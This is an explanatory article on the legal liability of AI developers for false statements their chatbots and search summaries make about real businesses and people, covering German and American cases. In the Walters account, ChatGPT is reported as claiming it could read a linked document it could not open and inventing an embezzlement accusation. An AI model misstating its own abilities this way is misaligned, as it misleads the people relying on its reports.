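# Liability for false AI statements about real businesses

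## How AI systems make false statements about real companies

Chatbots and search engines that answer questions in prose sometimes generate false statements about real businesses. Liability law determines when the developer, the company that builds or offers the AI system, must pay for the harm or stop the output. In July 2026, for example, a Google AI Overview (the machine-written summary above Google's search results) stated that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close on July 31. The Ontario bakery had no plans to close, but the summary had confused it with a bakery called Anna Mae's in Illinois that did. The owner of the Ontario bakery, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that customers had already been coming in to ask about the closure when someone sent her a screenshot.

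Herrfort got the error fixed by typing a complaint into Google's own AI search bar. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, noted that press accounts of the case identified no formal way to report such a mistake. Google's spokesperson attributed errors of this type to a shortage of good information on the web. That is at best a partial explanation, since Herrfort says a search for the bakery's own website turned up nothing about closing. The correct information existed, but the system applied the Illinois news to the wrong bakery.

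Researchers call an output like this a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model generates without support from its sources. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting likely continuations, using patterns from a very large body of writing. Its false statements about companies have several causes.

### Guessing, merging and unsupported summaries

The first cause is guesswork. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained on flawless text would still produce errors. Their proof compares writing a true statement with an easier job, judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and they use the model itself as the judge, by counting as valid anything to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The two error rates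 are then tied together:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ is a calibration term that is normally small after training. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the subtraction hardly matters, and no pattern in the data helps to predict the date. A model judging whether a birthday is correct is therefore close to chance, and a model writing one is often wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training.

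Much of what people ask about a small firm, such as the year it opened, who owns it and whether anyone has ever sued it, is as arbitrary as a person's birthday. Perhaps a single web page records these facts.

Later training could teach a model to abstain by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns, on average, a tenth of a point more than abstaining. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, the chatbots gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

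*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested models on companies' financial details and found that they gave more correct answers about companies with a higher stock-market value, but also more hallucinated ones. By contrast, *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about things that are rare in their training data, which would suggest that they make up more about smaller companies.

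*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's study of the internal workings of one of its Claude models, offers a possible reason. According to VentureBeat, the model has a default circuit that makes it decline to answer, and signals associated with a familiar subject switch that circuit off. Sometimes the model recognizes a name but lacks the facts, and the circuit switches off anyway, so the model invents an answer. If that holds generally, the companies most at risk are those whose names appear often but whose details seldom do. This is still conjecture. The financial study used models of the GPT-4o generation, and its companies all had a stock-market value, which makes them very different from small businesses such as a village bakery.

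The second cause is merging facts about different people or companies, as in Millbank. *AI & Your Business* (2024), from the law firm BCLP, calls this "libel by juxtaposition" and gives the example of *Battle v. Microsoft*, a suit over a summary on Microsoft's Bing search engine. According to the complaint, the summary first described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator who runs his own company, then used the word "However" to introduce the eighteen-year prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The two statements were true of different men. Companies may be confused in the same way just because they share a line of business. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI Overview that described a nonexistent state lawsuit against it. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the attorney general's real case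 was against other solar-finance companies.

Merging can happen even when the system has the correct page. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studied AI agents that search through and compare several items before they answer. It counted an error when the final answer attributed to the chosen item a feature that the item's own evidence did not support, and that feature was also supported by another item's evidence, requested by the user, or contradicted by the chosen item's evidence. For example, an agent would make this error if a shopper asked for a waterproof jacket and the agent described its chosen jacket as waterproof when nothing on the product page supported that.

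Across four models and four kinds of task, the share of runs with at least one such error ranged from 0.4% to 54.1%. In the worst combination, a Qwen model doing telecom customer service, every error came from another entity's data, and 17.1% of the runs that completed the task correctly still contained one. None of the four was a leading commercial model, and the researchers deliberately enriched the shopping sample with errors. The range shows how much the error rate depends on the model and the task, but it can't be used to estimate how often a Google user will encounter the problem.

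The third cause is inaccurate summarising. Many systems now use retrieval, which means they fetch documents and generate an answer from them, usually with links. Google has said that AI Overviews generally avoid the hallucinations of other language models for this reason. Retrieval supplies facts that a model lacks, but the summary can still contain sentences that don't match the pages behind it.

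### How often cited sources fail to support the answer

The largest recent measurement comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They split the overviews into single claims and compared 98,020 of those with the text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

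The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. The rate would drop to about 5.3% if those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them. In overviews for business and finance searches, 91.4% of claims were consistent with their sources, which is slightly better than average. The credibility of the cited sites had little relation to how faithful the summary was.

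Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Does the Citation Matter?*. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with a margin of 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. They attribute the difference from Xu and colleagues' result partly to harder questions and partly to a different checking tool. "Is this bakery closing?" is a short and simple question, so Xu and colleagues' lower error rate is probably the better guide for ordinary searches about a business.

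Neither figure measures how often statements are false, because an unsupported claim may well be true. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. About 91% of overviews contained the right answer to the question, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Google objected that the question set contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Evidence on whether missing support predicts falsehood is mixed. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the two in health answers, while *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), a study of chatbots that search the web, found that claims with no support in any page the system had retrieved were less factual than the rest. Those claims probably came from the model's training, so the problem of guessing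 applies to them too.

### Four kinds of false association

A false association is an output that ties a named entity (a real company, organisation or person identified by name) to a claim, act, work or product that is not its own. There are four kinds, which can be compared using an invented firm, Brindlemark Ladders. Brindlemark has forty employees in Ohio and makes aluminium ladders. Its T6 stepladder safely holds 300 pounds. It has never faced a lawsuit or published a safety guide, and it has no dealings with Vostrel, a maker of roof hooks that is also invented.

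| Kind of false association | Sample output about Brindlemark |
|---|---|
| False accusation against the firm | "The Ohio attorney general sued Brindlemark Ladders in 2024 for keeping customers' deposits on ladders it never delivered." |
| False statement about its goods or services | "The hinges on Brindlemark's T6 stepladder crack under loads above 150 pounds." |
| Invented material presented as the firm's own | "Brindlemark's 2023 safety guide says a ladder may stand on a table if a second person holds it." |
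| False endorsement or affiliation | "Brindlemark is an official partner of Vostrel and recommends Vostrel roof hooks." |

The deposits output, like the Wolf River output, casts doubt on the firm's honesty, while the hinge output casts doubt only on what the firm sells. False reports of closure are most like the hinge output, since they accuse nobody of anything but still keep customers away. News 5 Cleveland reported on one in July 2026, when a customer of the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, found a Google AI summary that listed the shop as permanently closed, at the wrong street number. The co-owner, Chanel Bush, had noticed falling sales for weeks without knowing why, but it is hard to show whether the summary caused the fall.

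Some complaints of this kind involve a true fact that the AI stated incompletely. Vice's *Pizza Joint Overwhelmed With Angry Customers Asking for Fake Deals* reports that a family restaurant in Wentzville, Missouri, warned customers not to rely on Google's AI for its specials. Midwest Frontier AI's *Three Ways Customers Learn About Your Business from Google AI* points out that the restaurant did sell a large pizza for the price of a small one, but only on Wednesdays, a condition the AI left out.

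Invented material is a particular worry for publishers. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the Indian news agency ANI has sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot attributed to ANI an interview that never took place. Unlike the other three outputs, the Vostrel output may not damage Brindlemark's reputation at all. Vostrel benefits from Brindlemark's name without paying for it, and Brindlemark loses control over what its name is used to endorse.

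One well-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), falls outside all four kinds. Air Canada's own chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy to a customer, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded the customer $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

### How a civil claim works

If Brindlemark sues the developer over the deposits output, it brings a civil claim, a private dispute in which the plaintiff asks a court to make the defendant pay money or change its conduct. Each type of claim has a fixed set of elements that the plaintiff has to prove. For defamation, Quinn Emanuel's memorandum lists publication to a third party, a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, the required degree of fault, and harm to reputation. A plaintiff who fails to prove even one of these loses the case, however plainly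 false the statement was. The burden of proof is mostly on the plaintiff, and the ordinary standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not", though a few elements require stronger proof.

Most rulings on AI statements so far have come before trial, and what a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the case.

In a motion to dismiss, filed early in the case, the developer argues that Brindlemark would have no claim even if every fact in its complaint were true. The judge assumes those facts are true when deciding the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it has not yet proved anything.

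Summary judgment comes after the motion to dismiss stage, once the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. One side then argues that the evidence leaves no real dispute for a trial to resolve. *Walters v. OpenAI* concerned ChatGPT's description of a nonexistent embezzlement lawsuit against the radio host Mark Walters. The Georgia court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss, but after reviewing the evidence, it granted the company summary judgment in May 2025.

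An interim injunction (American courts say "preliminary injunction") is an order to do or stop doing something while the dispute is still open. The judge acts quickly, on limited evidence, and may reach a different result after a full hearing. The injunction does not award damages. A Munich court issued one against Google in May 2026 over AI Overviews about two publishing companies.

Other disputes have left the public courts before any ruling on whether the developer was liable. The judge in *Battle v. Microsoft* sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024, and in August 2025 Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its chatbot's statements.

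## Whether the AI company is the legal author of the answer

A court has to decide whether an AI answer is the developer's own statement or other people's content that the developer passed along. A newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, while a search engine that links to the newspaper usually isn't, at least until someone complains about the link. An AI answer resembles both, because the developer's system composes the sentences but often takes the facts from pages that other people wrote. The Munich court that issued an injunction against Google in May 2026 treated the AI answer in that case as Google's own statement.

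### The Munich case

The plaintiffs were a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its titles through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. According to the Munich regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), someone searched on January 20, 2026 for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name.

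The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It said that customers of the supposed scam unknowingly ended up in paid subscriptions, received further demands after paying and could hardly reach anyone by phone, and that the firm kept changing its names to cover its tracks. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful. Six days later, an overview for another search added the accusation that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

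This was a merging error like the one in Millbank. The leading source for both overviews was a law firm's article warning readers about other companies, and it does not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it.

On February 2 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, also by email. They demanded a binding promise not to show the text again, with a penalty for breaking it. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyers complained again through the form. A search on February 10 still produced an overview with similar main points. On February 24 Google asked for more information. At some point before the judgment, the same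 search began to produce different overviews, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

Google argued that the case was over because its system had revised the text through machine learning. The court disagreed because the overviews vary from one search to the next, and even by Google's account nobody could rule out that the old claims would return. Only a binding promise would have removed that risk, and Google had not given one.

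On May 28 the court forbade Google to repeat eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary as the overviews had presented them. For each breach, a court can fine Google up to €250,000 or order its managers detained for up to six months. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. It ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher to pay 10%.

The publishers sought an order to stop, not damages, so they did not have to show that Google had been careless. Under the German civil code, a company whose reputation suffers from an unlawful statement can demand that whoever caused the harm stop, even if they were not at fault. Damages, which the Munich judgment does not address, are much harder to win because they normally require intent or negligence.

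### The court's reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement

German law separates a direct interferer, who causes the infringement, from an indirect interferer, who contributes to someone else's. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts have long treated conventional search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone has notified them of a manifest infringement. Google said that this rule also covered AI Overviews. It added that the publishers' complaint had not revealed a manifest infringement, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies.

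The distinction between the two groups depends on whether the operator has made the content its own. A court asks whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content, and it is supposed to be cautious before concluding that the operator had.

LG München I first considered the overview's wording. Unlike a list of links, the overview answered the question with "Yes". It also arranged its material under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as features of the alleged scam and steps the reader could take. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms. This argument applies to every AI Overview, even one that summarizes its sources perfectly, because they all use their own words and structure.

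The court gave more weight to the narrower point that the overview contained claims found in none of the search results. No website had connected the publishers with the companies in the law firm's article, so Google could not have been passing along a third party's content. Such claims are common if Xu and colleagues' figure of 11% is roughly right, though most presumably harm nobody.

Google relied on a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which had excused search engines from checking pages before linking to them. That court had reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, that a general duty to check might put them out of business, and that a search engine cannot investigate what a page says because it has no contact with whoever wrote it. The Munich judges thought none of this applied to overviews. They reasoned that people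 can find their way around the internet with links alone, and that Google can check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing its sentences with the pages they are based on.

Such a comparison would have exposed the false link to the subscription companies. It would not catch an error that an overview copies accurately from a source page, and the court did not suggest that it would. The court had in mind checking whether the sources support the answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer is true.

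In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible in principle for the search terms its autocomplete suggests, but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court considered that an AI overview goes well beyond autocomplete because it answers the user's question rather than just suggesting one.

The judges then considered whom else the publishers could have sued. The law firm had written nothing about them, and the operators of the other linked sites had not made the false statements either. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a company harmed by a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove would have no one to sue. This argument is good for hallucinations but weaker where an overview repeats a false claim from a website, because the victim can then also sue the website's operator.

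At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can click on the links to check. The court accepted that users can check the links. But under German press law, a publisher is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges applied the same rule to the overview, which was a complete answer and, in their view, gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

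The warning that Google attaches might matter here. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes a line in small grey type at the end of current overviews, saying that AI responses may include mistakes. TCI Law could not tell from the judgment whether that line was there in January, and doubts that it would have been enough, given its position and design. (In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia court gave ChatGPT's warnings considerable weight.)

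### What the Munich court left open and what the publishers lost

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. TCI Law reads it as a rejection of notice and takedown, under which a company is liable only if it fails to remove content after a complaint. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by Grünecker, another German law firm, emphasizes what a provider must do after a complaint and suggests that these duties may matter more to search companies than authorship.

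The judgment gives some support both to liability without notice and to liability only after a complaint. The court held that Google could not claim the notice-and-takedown protection of search engines, but a few paragraphs earlier it wrote that one might consider a duty to check only after somebody has pointed out a possible violation. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and even then Google had not compared the overview with its sources. The court did rule that once a complaint arrives, the duty to check is not limited to obvious violations. The judgment is therefore firm authority for cases in which the developer was told of a possible violation and did too little. It also provides a strong argument for liability when nobody has reported a false overview, but the court did not decide that question.

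Google also invoked the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online intermediaries. Articles 4 to 6 of the act protect companies that merely transmit, temporarily store or host information supplied by others. A host loses this protection if it knows of illegal content and fails to act promptly. The court saw two problems with this defense. A company that produces its own statements does more than host, and the act lets national courts order even a true host to stop an infringement, which is what the publishers wanted.

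Two other European laws did not help the publishers. Only natural persons have the right to have personal data erased, so a company can't invoke it. The EU's AI Act provides only for a complaint to a regulator, although the court borrowed the act's definition of a "provider" when it described Google's role.

The burden of proof helped the publishers a great deal, because German law requires whoever spreads a factual claim that damages a reputation to show that it is true. Google submitted as evidence bad customer reviews and forum posts about unfulfilled subscriptions, unfriendly service and unjustified reminders. The court said that reviews by unknown people do not prove that their contents are true, and that annoyance over a delivery is not evidence that anyone was tricked into subscribing.

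The same rule explains one of the two requests that failed. The publishers wanted Google to stop saying that they worked with a debt-collection company. Many respectable firms do that, so the court did not find the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof. The publishers therefore had to prove that the claim was false, but their sworn statement did not mention it.

The other failed request concerned the claim that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way. The court wrote that neither overview contained this claim and that readers might at most infer it. This is odd, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by warning, in almost the same words, of a known scheme that does this. Perhaps the judges took the sentence to describe the scheme and not the publishers, but they don't explain.

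The ruling is also provisional. Google announced an appeal, saying the case involved "specific and narrow errors" and did not concern how AI Overviews work in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* objects that Google has not explained where these narrow errors end and normal overviews begin. Google had one month to file. TCI Law, writing after the judgment, did not know whether it had done so, and no appeal decision has been reported. Full proceedings could still follow unless Google accepts the injunction as final.

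### Other German rulings

On June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a seemingly opposite result. A perfume maker had complained that Google's AI Overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper "scent twins", with links to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court rejected the trademark claim. A trademark owner can object only to someone who uses the mark in their own commercial communication. Google does not sell perfume, and a reasonably attentive user would see the overview as a search format that draws on other people's websites.

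Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that AI summaries are generated on the fly from external sources in response to a user's prompt, and that treating them as the provider's own statements would greatly expand liability and encourage companies to suppress too much. Grünecker also cites an EU code of practice on AI transparency, which gives providers duties without treating them as authors of every output. This last argument is weak because the code was not meant to settle who is responsible for a false accusation.

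The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The Berlin court relied on the fact that the overviews matched the ordinary search results and that a link backed every statement. In the Munich case, no source contained the damaging connection. A court could follow both decisions by treating a faithful summary as a search result and an invented claim as the company's own statement. But SKW Schwarz warns against relying on such a clear distinction, because the Munich court's reasoning also covers overviews that evaluate their sources and give advice without inventing anything. The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling in its appeal.

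In an earlier Hamburg case, Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X, stated there that the campaigning organization Campact received government money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* describes the statement as false. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI, Elon Musk's company. Because the post came from the chatbot's own account, xAI would have found it hard to describe it as a search result. The court also had to explain why it had jurisdiction over an American company. According to Hogan Lovells, it relied on the post being in German, directed at German users, and about a German association, rather than merely on Grok being available in Germany.

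Two weeks before that, a Frankfurt court had dismissed a surgeon's suit over an AI Overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges accepted in principle that an incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but found that this one was not false. The surgeon sued under competition law, which gives companies another way to sue when a false answer drives customers away without insulting anyone.

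A higher court in Hamm ruled on May 12, 2026 in another dispute under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno reads the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as converging on the view that companies own what their AI systems generate. That may prove right, but the Hamburg and Munich orders are both interim, the Frankfurt court's statement did not decide its case, and Vetrugno leaves out Berlin. This makes the Hamm appeal more important than usual, because German procedure does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction cases like the one in Munich.

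### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a customer posts a lie about a shop on a review site, the shop can sue the customer but not the site. Courts have read this protection broadly. Under *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a service keeps it even after being told that the content is false, whereas a European host that ignores such a complaint can lose its protection.

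Section 230 protects online services only for information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Someone who is partly responsible for a statement is therefore a provider of it, and cannot attribute it solely to another provider.

Suppose a chatbot falsely reports that Ohio's attorney general sued Brindlemark Ladders over customers' deposits. If nobody ever wrote that, it is hard to identify the other content provider that Section 230 immunity requires. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. When a developer's model invents a lawsuit, it contributes everything that makes the statement defamatory.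 Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives, have said that it does not cover such output. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned the same way during the Supreme Court's 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, suggesting that an AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than choose among other people's material. The Court then decided the case without interpreting the statute.

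The argument for immunity is that a language model originates nothing and only rearranges patterns from other people's text in response to the user's prompt, and that its developer never chose the particular sentence. On this view, it is a more elaborate search engine, and courts have protected search engines even when their automatic editing created a false impression. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man who searched for his own name found a Google snippet that ran a reference to indecency with a child into the title of his own, unrelated court case. The two cases were next to each other in a list of decisions. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had left the snippet up after he complained.

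That case closely resembles the merging errors of AI Overviews, and *Battle v. Microsoft* in particular. But every word in O'Kroley's snippet came from the third party's page, in the same order. Google had shortened the text, and a reader could misunderstand it. An overview that states in a new sentence that a publisher runs subscription traps adds a claim that the source does not contain.

Whether the developer is the legal author probably depends on how the false statement arose. The developer has the weakest case for immunity when the model guessed, because the statement has no source. The case is nearly as weak when the model merged facts from other people, because the false connection between those facts comes from the model. If an answer accurately repeats a false accusation from a website and links to it, the developer has a fairly strong argument that the website provided the information.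 The Munich and Berlin decisions suggest a similar distinction, although neither court applied a law like Section 230.

Recent appeals court decisions on recommendation algorithms conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's choice of which videos to recommend to a child was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover it. If choosing videos counts as a company's own expression, writing a paragraph should too. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 still protected Facebook when its software arranged and recommended other people's posts. However, those posts already existed, whereas an AI that invents a lawsuit produces the false claim itself.

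Developers have been slow to test this question in court. Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*, a defamation suit over its AI's statements, did not rest on Section 230. A company might avoid relying on Section 230 because a loss would create a precedent against it and because defamation law offers other defences.

Congress could settle the question. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defects. Under a law like that, a court would ask whether the system was badly designed and would have less need to decide who authored a particular sentence.

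Section 230 also has an exception for intellectual property law. If a chatbot falsely presents a company as another firm's partner and the company sues under trademark law, the statute may therefore not bar the claim, regardless of who counts as the author. The exception does not cover defamation or trade libel.

### Whether the First Amendment protects AI output

A developer that cannot use Section 230 as a defense may still invoke the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The amendment mainly affects how much a plaintiff has to prove and what a court may order. It would not automatically defeat Brindlemark's claim, because defamation is not fully protected speech.

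Those who favour protection point to the rights of developers and users. Some of a developer's choices about what its model should produce express views, much as an editor's do. As for users, the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive foreign political mail, whatever rights its foreign senders had. By the same reasoning, a government that banned chatbots from criticizing it would violate the rights of people who wanted to read the criticism, even if chatbots have no rights of their own.

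Opponents of this view reply that speech requires someone who means to say something. No employee of a developer expected its model to accuse a ladder maker of keeping deposits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot heavily, a federal judge in Florida wrote in May 2025 that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, the question remained open for later in the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the moderation of posts to an AI.

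LG München I classified the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, because fact and judgement were inseparable in it. The German constitution protects even unreasonable opinions, and Google could in principle rely on that protection. But the court gave it less weight than usual, because the opinion came from an algorithm and reflected no one's conviction, and because Google offers the feature mainly as a business. The strongest point against Google was that the opinion rested on a false factual claim, the supposed connection with the subscription companies.

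The two American defences are in some tension. To get Section 230 protection, a developer has to present the answer as someone else's information, but for the First Amendment it would like to present the answer as its own expression. The Third Circuit used this tension against TikTok. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a newspaper that prints readers' letters also has a First Amendment right to choose them. That argument is harder to make about a sentence that no outsider wrote.

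If courts decided that AI output was not speech, developers could lose two protections that speech receives. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that the First Amendment forbids states to impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the statement concerns a matter of public interest. American courts are also very reluctant to forbid a statement before a final finding that it is false. Without these protections, a state could hold even a careful developer liable, and a judge could more easily issue an early order like the one in Munich. In *Walters*, the Georgia court applied the ordinary fault rules to ChatGPT's output, as it would have for a newspaper.

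## Defamation: false accusations and what readers take from them

Even if the developer is the legal author of an AI answer, a company that the answer falsely accuses has to prove the rest of its case. When the accusation is of wrongdoing, the usual claim is defamation. Each American state has its own version, but most stay close to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow. The plaintiff generally needs all of the following:

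- The statement asserts a fact, and the fact is false. "Brindlemark's ladders are ugly" is an opinion, and nobody can prove it false.
- Readers would understand the statement to be about the plaintiff. Lawyers call this identification.
- The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would lower the plaintiff in other people's eyes or put them off dealing with it.
- The defendant published it, which in law means communicating it to at least one person other than the plaintiff.
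- No privilege protects it. An accurate summary of a real court filing is usually privileged even if the filing itself is full of falsehoods, but an invented filing gets no such protection.
- The defendant was at fault, which means at least negligent.
- The statement caused harm, or is of a kind that the law presumes to be harmful.

### What a company can claim

A company can sue for defamation as a person can, but only over harm to its business reputation. It may recover for lost customers, lost credit and the cost of correcting the story, but not for humiliation and distress, which only a person can claim. If an accusation against the company upsets its owner, the owner has no separate claim unless readers would take the accusation to be about the owner too.

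Some accusations are so likely to cause damage that courts traditionally presume it, and the plaintiff does not have to prove the loss of any particular sale. These include accusing someone of a serious crime and accusing a business of conduct that makes it unfit for its trade, such as cheating customers.

The Supreme Court considered this presumption in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. In fact, a former employee had filed, and a teenager the agency paid to read court papers had attributed the filing to the firm. AI systems also make the error of attributing one party's actions to another. The jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Court let the award stand.

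The Court did so because a confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. When a statement does concern the public, *Gertz* allows presumed or punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts might treat a chatbot's false report of a bankruptcy, read by one supplier, like the Greenmoss report, but they probably would not treat a false report of a government lawsuit that way.

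### *Walters v. OpenAI*

According to the law firm Haynes Boone, *Walters v. OpenAI* was the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on AI defamation. The most detailed account of the chats at issue is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which argues OpenAI's side but cites the chat logs throughout.

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun news site AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. He already had a copy of it and a press release about it. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary.

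Riehl then opened a new chat and pasted in only the complaint's web address. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it replied that it could not read or retrieve documents. He entered the address again. This time ChatGPT apologized and described a lawsuit accusing an unnamed foundation treasurer of embezzlement. When Riehl asked whether it could read the document, ChatGPT said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT produced one.

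Riehl knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him the story was made up. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl was sure it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the accusation. Walters sued a month later, without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

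Riehl had received several warnings that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. He had twice accepted OpenAI's terms of use, which stated that output might not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts". A similar warning appeared directly below the text box throughout the chat. When he asked for news reports of the case, the reply stated that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the case was filed.

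On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out.

Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a statement could reasonably be understood as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff, and she applied it to a reader in Riehl's position. Such a reader knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, had received the warnings, and had learned from the chat that the program could not open the document. Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl himself did not believe the output.

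To show fault, Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Cason answered that that argument would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. Walters also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. As a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove actual malice, and he could not.

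The damages ground was the simplest, because Walters had admitted under oath that the output did him no harm. A court can normally presume harm from an accusation of embezzlement, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. Walters could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction first.

Two of these grounds depend heavily on unusual facts. Few readers of a false accusation have the original document, sit on the board of the organization concerned and know the accused personally, and few plaintiffs testify that they lost nothing. The fault ground depends more on how Walters ran his case, since another plaintiff could hire an expert to rebut OpenAI's.

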